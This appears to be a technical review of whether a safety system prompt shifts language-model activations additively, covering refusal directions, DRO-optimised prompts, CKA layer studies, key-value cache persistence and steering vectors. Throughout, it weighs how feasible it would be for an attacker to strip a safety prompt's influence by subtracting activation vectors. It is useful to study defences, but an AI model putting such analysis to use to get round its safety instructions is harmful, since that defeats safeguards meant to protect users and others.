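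Subtraction still works at the layer where the shift is constant. Subtracting (0, 3) before the normalisation step restores both activations, and everything computed from them alone is then correct. But if the subtraction happens at a later layer, the layers in between have already turned the constant shift into a varying one.

### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of a prompt as a change to the model's weights. An MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the output of the attention layer without the context, and A(C,x) its output with the context C. They look for a matrix M that makes the MLP treat the first as if it were the second:

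(W + M) A(x) = W A(C,x)

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

M = W [A(C,x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

When M multiplies A(x), the last two factors cancel to 1 and leave W[A(C,x) − A(x)], the missing part. M maps any vector at right angles to A(x) to zero. In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the full correction includes the vector A(C,x) − A(x) as well as a matrix. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

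The equivalence is algebraic, so it holds for any text and even for untrained weights. The model's weights never change while it reads a prompt. Computing M requires first running the attention layer with the context, so the formula doesn't make it faster to predict a prompt's effect.

M depends on x, which matters more for subtraction. In the earlier example, A(x) was (1, 0) for both queries, but the shifts were (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.4). A single matrix would have to turn (1, 0) into two different results, which is impossible unless W maps both shifts to the same vector. Dherin and colleagues infer that, in general, no fixed update can represent a context exactly.

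They also work out a simpler case, linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division by total weight. There the context contributes

(sum of v kᵀ over the prompt's tokens) × query vector

The sum in brackets is the same for every query, so the prompt reduces to a fixed matrix. But the shift that matrix produces differs for each query vector.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, every layer and blocks with normalisation. Each position gets its own update. In small transformers trained on regression, the updates for the last token pointed in unrelated directions at different layers. If the same is true of language models, subtracting a prompt's influence will require a separate vector for each layer.

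### The best fixed vector

An approximation may still be good enough. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ask which single vector comes closest to all the token-specific ones, δ(1) to δ(n). They measure closeness by total squared error. For any candidate vector u, that error splits into two parts:

sum of ‖δ(i) − u‖² = sum of ‖δ(i) − mean‖² + n ‖mean − u‖²

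The second part is zero when u is the mean, so the mean is the best choice. Mazzawi and colleagues call this mean the thought vector. They think this result justifies the common practice of making steering vectors (vectors added to activations to change behaviour) from average differences.

This is the same operation as mean-centring a batch. The thought vector for a prompt is the attention layer's version of b(S), the average prompt shift. The first part of the error is the total squared size of the interactions, and no choice of vector can reduce it.

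Mazzawi and colleagues added a thought matrix to capture some of the remaining variation. The matrix is the least-squares fit to the token-specific updates, so it can correct for any part of the shift that changes linearly with the attention output. They fitted the vectors and matrices together, layer by layer, on Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They then compared the patched model without an instruction to the original model with it.

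| Task | With the instruction | Patched, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic and translation patches. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch cut the share of toxic text from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as the instruction did, but its rewrites were somewhat less similar to the reference versions (a score of 62, against 68 with the instruction).

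When the test questions were worded differently from those used to fit the patch, accuracy on the dictionary task fell from 91% to 43% with 32 entries but stayed at 100% with one or two. This fits what Petrov and colleagues found in their toy models. A fixed edit can select a skill the model already has, such as translating, but does less well when the right output depends on matching the question to a particular item in the prompt. By that reasoning, a general instruction to be careful should be easier to approximate with a fixed edit than a long list of rules and exceptions.

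These results probably overstate how well subtraction would work. The patches included matrices at every layer, and Mazzawi and colleagues don't report how well the vectors would work alone. They also added a prompt's effect to a model that had never seen the prompt. Removing the effect from a model that has just read the prompt is harder, because the prompt is still in the cache.

### What stays in the cache

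*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the key-value cache as the model's internal state. Given the cache and the next token, the model needs nothing else from the earlier text. To return a model to its unprompted state, an edit would therefore have to make the whole cache match the one the model would have built without the system prompt.

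Subtracting a vector at one token does much less than this. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports an experiment that made a single change to a model's activation just before it answered with a two-digit number. The change could affect that token's cached keys and values in layers 30 to 35, but it left the entries for layers 0 to 29, and for all earlier tokens, unchanged. In one case, the first digit was 1 with or without the edit, but the edit changed the full answer from 17 to 15. Swapping all the affected cache entries between the two runs swapped the answers exactly, so the edit had acted on the second digit through the cache.

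A correction at the last input token would carry forward in the same way, because later tokens attend to that token's corrected entries. But they also attend to the uncorrected entries of the system prompt and of every earlier token in the user's message.

One remedy is to delete the prompt's entries from the cache. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes how memory-saving methods routinely delete cache entries, keeping only those for the tokens they score as most important. After the prompt's entries are deleted, new tokens can no longer attend to the prompt, so a(x) is zero.

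But the user's message comes after the system prompt, and the model processed it while the prompt was visible. Take a single word in that message:

1. In the first layer, its key and value come from the word itself, so they contain nothing from the prompt.
2. The first layer's attention then reads the prompt and adds the result to the word's residual stream.
3. From the second layer on, the model computes the word's keys and values from that altered stream and stores them.
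4. Deleting the prompt's entries leaves these stored keys and values in place, and the answer continues to draw on them.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) studied this problem in caches that hold outdated information. It cites several recent papers in which later tokens' states kept information from a source after someone had edited or hidden the source's own entries. Some questions in its own experiments concerned the earlier state of affairs and required combining several facts. Recomputing the later states from the retained text lowered accuracy on these questions by 20 to 41 percentage points, while keeping the existing states and only closing the gaps between them had little effect. The later states evidently held relations that the retained text alone could not supply. A safety prompt is different from an outdated fact, but the mechanism applies to any text that comes before other text.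 If the model represents a request as dangerous while reading it under a safety prompt, that representation can remain after the prompt is deleted.

Recomputing every token after the prompt, with the prompt absent, removes all of these traces, but this is the same as running the model without a system prompt, so no vector is needed. An alternative is to delete the prompt's entries and subtract an average shift from each later token at each layer. This would address both places where the prompt persists, but each subtraction would leave behind the interaction between the prompt and the later text, and the layers above would build on those errors.

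## Do safety prompts shift every query in the same way?

The idea that a safety prompt shifts every query in much the same way goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who considered two explanations for why safety prompts work. One is that a model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without the prompt's help. The other is that the model can already distinguish them but often complies anyway, and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse.

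To test this, the researchers needed harmful and harmless questions that were otherwise alike. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture a family trip on camera. They discarded pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand and matched the two groups for length. The eight models, each with about 7 billion parameters, then answered the 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with no system prompt and with each of the three safety prompts: the standard LLaMA-2 prompt, a shortened version of it, and one written by Mistral.

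Zheng and colleagues recorded the activation of the last input token in the top layer. This vector has thousands of coordinates, so they reduced it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then further directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones and capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. In plots of the first two components, harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably improve the separation, which counts against the first explanation.

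The three prompts also moved the questions in similar directions. To interpret this movement, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, measured how often the model refused, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts refusal from a question's position among the components. They defined the refusal direction as the direction in which predicted refusal rises. The prompts usually moved questions, including harmless ones, partly along this direction, which supports the second explanation. *HARC* (2026) later found a similar split between recognising harm and refusing in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

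### What the plots leave out

The additive hypothesis requires a given prompt to shift every query in the same way. There is less evidence for this than there is that different prompts shift queries in similar directions. The plots use one arrow for the movement of harmful questions and another for harmless ones, so they don't show how much individual questions depart from the arrow for their group. Zheng and colleagues also remark that the movement toward refusal is especially clear for harmful questions, which hints that the shift is uneven. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a later paper on controlling safety instructions, describes the same result as a uniform shift of both groups, which is a stronger claim than the original study makes.

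Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the separation between two groups of queries unchanged. An uneven shift can leave it nearly unchanged too, so unchanged separation does not show that a safety prompt shifts every query in the same way. For example, if a straight line already divides the groups almost perfectly, moving one group further away hardly improves the division.

The first two components accounted for between 23% (Code Llama) and 55% (LLaMA-2) of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest is probably ordinary variation between questions on different topics, but some could be interaction between the prompt and the query. PCA is poor at finding a shift that differs from query to query in many directions, even though it easily finds one that many points share. Suppose a prompt moves every activation by 3 along one axis and by 0.2, up or down at random, along each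 of 400 others. The random part has a length of 0.2 × √400 = 4, so it is larger than the shared part. But it is only 0.2 along each axis, so a plot of the top two components would show an almost uniform shift.

Refusal rates can't show whether safety prompts shift every query in the same way, because the same shift has different consequences for queries at different distances from the boundary. The rates also depend on how researchers count. In their main figures, Zheng and colleagues count a harmful question as a failure if the model complied in any of the 20 answers. By that measure, the shortened LLaMA-2 prompt reduced Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's failures only from 65% to 55% of questions, but compliance fell from 52% to 23% of individual answers. Under the standard prompt, LLaMA-2's refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 21% of questions, but only from 2.7% to 5.6% of answers.

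### A prompt that moves queries in opposite directions

Zheng and colleagues then designed a prompt whose effect depends on the query. A model turns each word of a prompt into a vector before the first layer. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts with the vectors of a written safety prompt and adjusts them by training, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Let f be the refusal score from the logistic regression, x₀ the activation for a query under the written prompt, and x the activation under the adjusted prompt. The main part of the training penalty is

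- −log σ(f(x) − f(x₀)) for a harmful query
- −log [1 − σ(f(x) − f(x₀))] for a harmless query

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty falls as harmful queries move toward refusal and harmless ones move away from it. A second, similar term helps preserve the distinction between harmful and harmless queries. A third discourages changes outside the first four principal components, so that the model still writes well.

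The training used only the 200 questions from the first experiment. On average across the eight models, starting from the standard LLaMA-2 prompt, it had these effects on new requests:

| | Written prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Refused harmless questions | 7.1% | 2.0% |
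| Preferred to an older OpenAI model's answers on ordinary tasks | 62.5% | 63.5% |

Without the main part of the penalty, compliance on the two harmful sets was 7.8% and 10.0%, so most of the gain came from moving queries along the refusal direction. Removing the third term lowered the score on ordinary tasks to 52.6%.

The gains also held when each harmful request included extra text optimised to defeat LLaMA-2's refusals. Average compliance with these requests was 54.1% with no system prompt, 13.3% with the written prompt and 3.1% after DRO. The written prompt evidently affects more than plainly worded questions.

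DRO shows that a prompt's shift can differ between queries. If it differs between harmful and harmless queries, subtracting a single constant cannot correct it for both, as in the earlier example of treating a prompt as a batch.

The changes to the prompt were small. When Zheng and colleagues translated the adjusted vectors back into their nearest words, 18 of 24 optimised prompts were identical to the originals, and the other six differed slightly. So a prompt does not have to be radically different to shift queries unevenly. However, the adjusted vectors don't exactly match those of any real words, so nobody could type them as text. A written prompt that listed both what to refuse and what to answer might have a similar effect, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that.

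DRO doesn't restore the unprompted state for harmless queries either. *The Safety Operator* points out that DRO pushes their activations away from refusal relative to where the written prompt put them. The penalty doesn't guarantee that they end up where they would have been with no prompt.

### How many layers does a safety prompt change?

Zheng and colleagues looked only at the top layer. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured activations at every layer of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general queries, covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, under 20 short system prompts in five categories. They compared the activations with those from runs without a system prompt.

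Their measure was the linear form of CKA, the similarity score that Wang and colleagues applied to trained prefixes. For one query and one layer, let X be a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of the activation, and let Y be the same table with the system prompt present. After subtracting the mean from every column,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both tables, apart from rotation and overall scale. Usama and Chang averaged the score over the queries and counted a layer as altered if the average was below 0.95. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the results were:

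| Category | Example of an instruction | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Answer as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Be a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The figure for safety prompts was statistically indistinguishable from that for minimal prompts. The gap between persona and safety prompts persisted in larger models. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, the figures were 81.5% for personas and 9.1% for safety prompts, and in Qwen-2.5-72B they were 33.0% and 5.1%. Prompt length does not explain the gap, because the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8.

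Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts have a shallow effect. On their account, the instruction is represented throughout the model but has little effect on its processing until near the output, which would help explain why attackers can so often get around safety prompts.

The centring step allows a different reading, because it hides any shift that all the tokens share, however large. With only one coordinate, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two lists of values, which makes this easy to check:

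| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | CKA against no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Prompt adds 10 to every token | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Prompt adds 3 to the last token only | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.89 |

Under Usama and Chang's threshold, the layer would count as unaltered in the second row and altered in the third, although the total movement is ten times larger in the second. So we would expect a score near 1 if safety prompts did almost nothing, but also if they added a large constant vector to every token. As a control, the researchers also calculated cosine similarity, which such a vector does affect, and found that it had almost no correlation with CKA (0.03).

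However, the high scores are not evidence for the additive hypothesis, because each table contains the tokens of a single query, while the hypothesis is about the same token position in different queries. A prompt could move all the tokens of a cooking question by one vector and all the tokens of a question about explosives by another, and CKA would still be 1 for both. The low scores for personas don't rule out the hypothesis either. They show that tokens within a query moved by different amounts, but the last token might still have moved by the same vector in every query. To test the hypothesis, the rows of the table would have to come from different queries.

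CKA is also insensitive to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that, for small changes, the drop below 1 grows with the square of the change that remains after centring. If a persona lowers a layer's score to 0.90, the same pattern of change at half the strength would lower it only to about 0.975, and the layer would count as unaltered. Some of the contrast between 50.3% and 7.3% may therefore come from the threshold exaggerating a moderate difference in strength.

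Short queries create a further problem, because CKA tends toward 1 when a table has many more columns than rows. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for its approximate value on unrelated random data. For two tables with N rows and P columns each, it simplifies to

P / (P + N + 1)

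With 20 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, two tables of random noise would have a CKA score of about 0.995. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is smaller, and persona prompts did lower the score below 0.95 in half the layers. The ranking of the categories probably still holds, since every category used the same queries. But a high score for a short query is weak evidence that the activations changed little. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA that stays near zero for unrelated data.

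### Opposite instructions and readable shifts

One of the four prompts in the safety category told the model that it had no restrictions. Usama and Chang compared its layer-by-layer CKA scores with those of the three restrictive prompts and found an average correlation of 0.997. They infer that restricting a model and lifting its restrictions use the same computational pathways.

The scores measure how much each layer changed, but not the direction of the change. If one prompt pushed every activation toward refusal and the other pushed it equally far the other way, their profiles would be identical. A high correlation between profiles would fit the view that a single direction controls refusal, which Usama and Chang cite in support, but it could also arise because some layers respond more strongly than others to any short instruction. Comparing profiles for unrelated prompts, such as a safety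 rule and a formatting rule, would help separate these explanations.

In another test, the one most relevant to subtraction, they trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the prompt's category from the prompt shift D(S,q). In the 14 smaller models, the classifier was right 97.8% of the time on average and more than 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. No linear classifier could do this if the shifts varied wildly between queries in every direction, so some part of the shift must be fairly consistent.

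That part could still be small. Suppose a safety prompt shifts two queries by (1, 5) and (1, −5), and a persona shifts them by (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). A classifier could identify the prompt perfectly from the first coordinate. But the average shift for the safety prompt is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves an error of 5 for each query. The classifier's accuracy shows that the average shifts differ detectably between prompts, but subtraction works only if each query's shift is also close to its prompt's average.

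The classifier may also have learned to recognise particular prompts rather than categories. It had 1,900 examples, from 19 prompts and 100 queries. If the researchers divided these at random into training and test sets, as is usual, nearly every prompt would appear in both. Recognising particular prompts would weaken the evidence that models represent a general category of safety instructions. It would matter less for subtraction, because an attacker would measure the shift caused by one known prompt.

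The CKA scores and the classifier results come from general queries, most of which the model has no reason to refuse even with a safety prompt. If a safety prompt affects harmful queries differently, these experiments would miss much of that effect.

Usama and Chang's causal test has a similar limit. They replaced activations with those from the unprompted run, first in the five most altered layers and then, separately, in the five least altered. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the most altered layers changed the output more. But they used ten programming tasks and measured what fraction of the output looked like code, so the test shows that the most altered layers matter for the format of an answer. Testing whether the apparently unaltered layers carry a safety prompt's effect on refusal would require the same replacement on harmful requests.

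### Moving the threshold for refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth collected a different kind of evidence by measuring how models behave. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They also varied how clearly each prompt stated its rule. They tested each of ten open models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

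They summarised refusals with discriminability d′ and the criterion c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. Rearranging the earlier definitions gives the refusal rates that any pair of values implies. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z,

share of unsafe requests refused H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of safe requests refused F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

On average, c was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models tested. With prompts that favour answering, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests (H = Φ(0.647)) and about 4% of safe ones (F = Φ(−1.753)). With prompts that favour refusing, it would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests (H = Φ(0.898)) and about 7% of safe ones (F = Φ(−1.502)), without separating the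 two any better.

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared the two effects using partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no factor in the analysis explains. The prompt's family had a value of 0.286 for the criterion (c) and 0.080 for discriminability (d′). Clearer wording also changed the criterion more than discriminability. As prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

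Three of the 13 models were frontier systems (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the refusal analysis covered only 28 to 30 requests for each. The 28 requests that all the models shared included just eight unsafe ones, so one request could change a model's refusal rate on them by 12.5 percentage points. The main result doesn't depend on the frontier models, since the contrast was larger for the ten open models alone, at 0.360 against 0.063. It is less clear how well the result describes the frontier models.

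Classification errors are another concern. A small language model labelled each answer without seeing the request. A human rater checked 105 answers from the frontier models and called 21 of them refusals. The small model labelled 18 of those 21 as refusals, but it also gave that label to six answers that the rater saw as offering safe help.

A change in criterion is, for several reasons, weaker evidence for the additive hypothesis than it seems, even though it looks like the effect of a constant shift along the refusal direction.

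The low score for discriminability partly reflects disagreement between models. The analysis estimates one average effect for each prompt family, so if a family raises d′ in one model and lowers it in another, the difference counts as unexplained variation. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the effects on d′ varied between models. Someone trying to subtract a prompt from one model needs to know how uneven the shift is within that model.

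A modest change in d′ can also mean a very uneven shift. Suppose a prompt lowers c by 0.25 and raises d′ by 0.2, which is about the difference between some prompt families' averages. By the formulas above, the prompt moves unsafe requests toward refusal by 0.35 and safe ones by only 0.15. The main analysis also leaves out the runs with no system prompt, so it compares prompts only with each other and would not show an uneven effect that they all shared.

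Zheng and colleagues' counts allow a rough comparison with no prompt at all. In six of their eight models, the unprompted refusal rate for either harmful or harmless questions was exactly 0% or 100%, which makes the size of a shift impossible to calculate. Vicuna, one of the other two, gave 2,000 answers to each kind of question under each condition:

| System prompt | Harmful: refusals | Harmless: refusals | Shift in z, harmful | Shift in z, harmless |
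|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,941 | 5 | | |
| LLaMA-2 standard | 1,994 | 48 | +0.86 | +0.83 |
| Mistral | 1,998 | 44 | +1.20 | +0.79 |
| LLaMA-2 shortened | 1,994 | 14 | +0.86 | +0.35 |

The standard prompt moved both groups almost equally, while the shortened one seems to have moved harmful questions more than twice as far as the other group. This suggests that the prompt's wording may affect how evenly it shifts the two groups. However, the numbers are uncertain because they rest on a handful of exceptions among repeated answers to the same questions, and because the researchers used different methods to identify refusals in each group.

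Even a perfectly constant d′ would leave room for interaction. Suppose a prompt moves queries toward refusal by 0.25 on average, and the size of the shift varies from query to query with a standard deviation that is also 0.25. If this variation has nothing to do with whether a query is harmful, it only adds a little to the spread within each group. A d′ of 2.4 becomes

2.4 / √(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 2.33

An interaction as large as the average shift would therefore lower discriminability by only 0.07, which would be hard to detect in this experiment. Refusal scores also omit any change at right angles to the refusal direction, and a prompt's effect there on the content and style of an answer could differ from query to query.

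Finally, we cannot tell from refusal rates whether the prompt moved the evidence or the threshold. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, a comment on experiments with human reasoning, explains that a shift in how strong the evidence seems and a shift in the threshold can fit the same answers equally well. Psychologists sometimes use response times to separate the two. In *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, people judged whether images looked happy or sad. Either shift could make one answer more common, but a lower threshold for that answer would also make people give it faster than the other one.

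Activations can help distinguish between safety prompts that produce the same refusal rate in different ways. A prompt might add a refusal vector to the activation of the last token in the user's message, in which case subtracting that vector could undo the effect. Or it might leave that token's activation almost unchanged at a given layer and affect later layers, which can still attend to the prompt through the key-value cache. There would then be almost nothing to subtract at that layer.

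## When do the effects of instructions and context fail to add up?

The studies of safety prompts leave open how much of a prompt shift a single vector can account for. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured this for other prompts with their five kinds of map, which range from a translation (the same vector added for every input) to a nonlinear map.

### What a single vector explains

The researchers tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). Each of the six datasets contained between 1,000 and 1,920 texts or images that varied in two ways. The short stories, for instance, each had one of eight topics and one of eight emotions. The researchers gave a model every story twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?"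 They recorded the activation of the last input token at every layer, then fitted each kind of map from the first set of activations to the second.

To check that the maps worked on new material, they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the stories into five parts, fitted the maps on four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The score was

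R² = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error with no map)

With no map, the error is the whole shift. The best translation is the average shift b, which leaves only the interaction I. So, apart from estimation error, a translation scores

R² = ‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + average of ‖I‖²)

The interaction can be large even when a translation scores high. If it scored 0.8, the typical interaction would still be half as long as the average shift.

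Translation, which adds a single vector to the activations, explained the largest share of the shift in all six groups of prompt pairs. Affine maps added the next largest amount, followed by rotations with a single rescaling. Translation did best in the early layers, but the prompts also changed the activations least there. The squared shift was 0.01% to 1% of the activations' squared length in early layers and 10% to 100% at the top.

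A translation also can't change the distances between stories. A joyful story and a sad one, both about careers, may lie close together when the model has to name the topic, but they need to move apart when it has to name the emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared the distances after each map with the pattern that the correct labels would produce. Rotations with a single rescaling didn't help, because they preserve the order of the distances. Affine maps were the simplest maps that nearly recovered the pattern found under the second prompt, and nonlinear maps did slightly better.

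To test behaviour, the researchers then replaced the last input token's activation at a single layer with its mapped version while the model answered one question. They searched up to 50 tokens of output for keywords to check whether the answer addressed the right attribute and whether it was correct. Translation alone changed the answers substantially, and each more general map brought them closer to those under the second prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that the part of the shift left over after translation matters more for behaviour than its size suggests. This makes sense for the stories, because a fixed vector can switch every answer from topics to emotions, but whether "joy" or "sadness" is correct depends on the story.

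None of the prompts tested was a safety prompt, and each was compared with another prompt, never with no prompt. It is unclear which way this biases the result. A safety prompt leaves the user's request unchanged, so the model may need to rearrange its activations less than when it has to answer a new question about the same text. On the other hand, pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether a text expresses joy or sadness, relied more on rotations and affine maps than other pairs did. A safety prompt such as "refuse if the request is harmful" also contains a yes/no question about a text, so its effect may rely more on them too.

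The success of affine maps may not help much with subtraction either. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted and tested them on stories with the same eight emotions, so an affine map could infer a story's emotion from its activation and move the activation toward the group for that emotion. A similar map for a safety prompt might have to infer how harmful a request is.

### Effects that add in a model's outputs

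Other studies look for additivity in the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. The result depends on the scale. For an answer with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, while p itself has to stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an instruction adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal for every request:

| Request | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
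|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 4 | 6 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Borderline | 0 | 2 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Harmless | −4 | −2 | 1.8% | 11.9% |

The prompt has the same effect on both requests in log-odds, but it raises the refusal rate by 38 percentage points for the borderline request and by less than 2 for the plainly harmful one. A given change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1, so an uneven change in refusal rates is not evidence that the prompt and the request interact. Gupta and Tanwisuth's z scale deals with the same problem.

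Experiments on repeated instructions can make saturation look stronger than it is. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) tested one instruction in up to three places in the input. One copy gave an average of 73.44% on a measure of the answer's wording, and a second copy added only 1.38 points. The paper describes this as strong saturation, with most of the gain coming from the first copy. But its analysis of additivity set the score without the instruction to zero, so the first copy's measured contribution includes anything the model would have scored without it.

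Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira reported a clearer case of additivity in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026). They represented each model as a vector of the log probabilities it gave to a fixed set of responses, with one coordinate per prompt-response pair. They then measured how the vector shifted when they added "Let's think step by step" to the end of each prompt, when they repeated the whole prompt, and when they did both. Across 552 models, the sum of the two separate shifts predicted the shift from both edits with a median relative error of 0.062.

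That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers divided the error by the distance between the model under both edits and the average unedited model, which includes differences between models unrelated to the prompt. If a model were 10 units from the average and the edits moved it 1 unit at right angles to that difference, an interaction of 0.6 units would give a relative error of only about 0.06. The average log-probability of the responses provides stronger evidence, since its change under both edits had a correlation of 0.987 with the sum of its changes under each edit alone.

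The study also tests a different kind of additivity from the one that subtraction needs. It shows that two edits interfere little with each other, but not that either edit has the same effect on every query. Each prompt has its own coordinates, so an edit could raise the log-probability of one response by 5, lower another by 3, and still combine perfectly with a second edit.

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) tested whether the effects of irrelevant context on a language model's answers add up. They placed lists of animals before an unrelated question, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, and fitted an additive model in which each animal adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the answer. They did the same with other irrelevant text, including paraphrases and typing errors in a story. On lists and texts not used for fitting, the additive model typically explained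 about 75% of the variation in log-odds, though this ranged from roughly 30% to 99%.

A smaller experiment measured the interactions directly. It used a list with ten places, each holding one of two animals, and tested all 1,024 combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the separate effects of the animals explained 87.3% of the variation, and adding interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8%.

They also reworded the sentence around the list in 15 ways while keeping the lists the same. Rewording raised or lowered the log-odds for all the lists together, and the animals' effects stayed about the same. This is close to the additive effect that subtraction requires, if the sentence stands for the system prompt and the list for the query. However, the sentence contained no rule that applied to only some of the animals.

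Even if effects added perfectly in log-odds, that would be weak evidence that they add across the whole activation. The log-odds between two answers depend on only one direction in the final activation, after normalisation, so they don't measure interactions at right angles to it. Refusal scores have the same limitation.

### Where effects add inside a model

Some parts of a model seem to add up contributions from context. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studied prompts that show a model several solved examples of a task. Certain attention heads combined information from the examples into a vector that represents the task, and the examples' contributions added up almost linearly. Attention determined the size of each example's contribution, much as attention to a system prompt can vary with the query. The paper does not rule out nonlinear interactions in later layers.

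In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models lists of four words from one category, such as sports or birds. They measured how the last word's activation in the list differed from its activation alone, then subtracted the average difference across many lists. The remainder still depended on the category, and one linear map could predict it from the average of the words' initial vectors. For new lists from familiar categories, the map achieved more than 80% of the best similarity possible for any method that ignores word order.

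So the variation that a fixed vector misses can contain information. In this case it encoded the meaning of the context, and a single linear map captured much of it. But the best possible similarity was only about 0.6, because shuffling the same four words changed the shift considerably.

### A shift that belongs to its wording

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an attacker who doesn't know the exact safety prompt could remove its influence by subtracting a vector measured from a similar one. Noël tested how much a direction in activation space linked to a model's awareness of being evaluated depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Noël wrote six prompts telling a model that it is being tested and six suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël put the same task texts into both prompts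 and took the difference between the average activations.

In ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of 0.3749. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. When Noël kept the wording the same and used two separate halves of the task texts, the cosine was 0.9995.

A cosine of 0.37 is too low for one vector to replace another. If two shifts have the same length and this cosine, subtracting one from the other leaves an error of

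√(2 − 2 × 0.3749) ≈ 1.12

times the original shift, which is worse than subtracting nothing. Shrinking the borrowed vector to its best size still leaves an error of 0.93. Safety prompts may have more in common than these wordings did, since the three that Zheng and colleagues tested moved queries in similar directions. But those comparisons used only the first two principal components.

Noël's results are more encouraging for a known wording. The direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. If the interaction is at right angles to the average shift, this means the interaction is only about 12% as long as that shift. However, Noël averaged the activations over all the input tokens, including those of the wording itself. Wording tokens that come before the task text have the same activations whatever the text is, which makes the shifts look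 more alike.

The cosine between the two halves was 0.9835 when computed from only the last token, as in most studies of subtraction. This is still high, but it compares averages, and averaging hides interactions. Suppose each text's interaction is as long as the average shift and points in an unrelated direction. With m texts in each half, the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 1/m), which is 0.984 for 60 texts. The two averages would agree closely even though neither matched any single text well.

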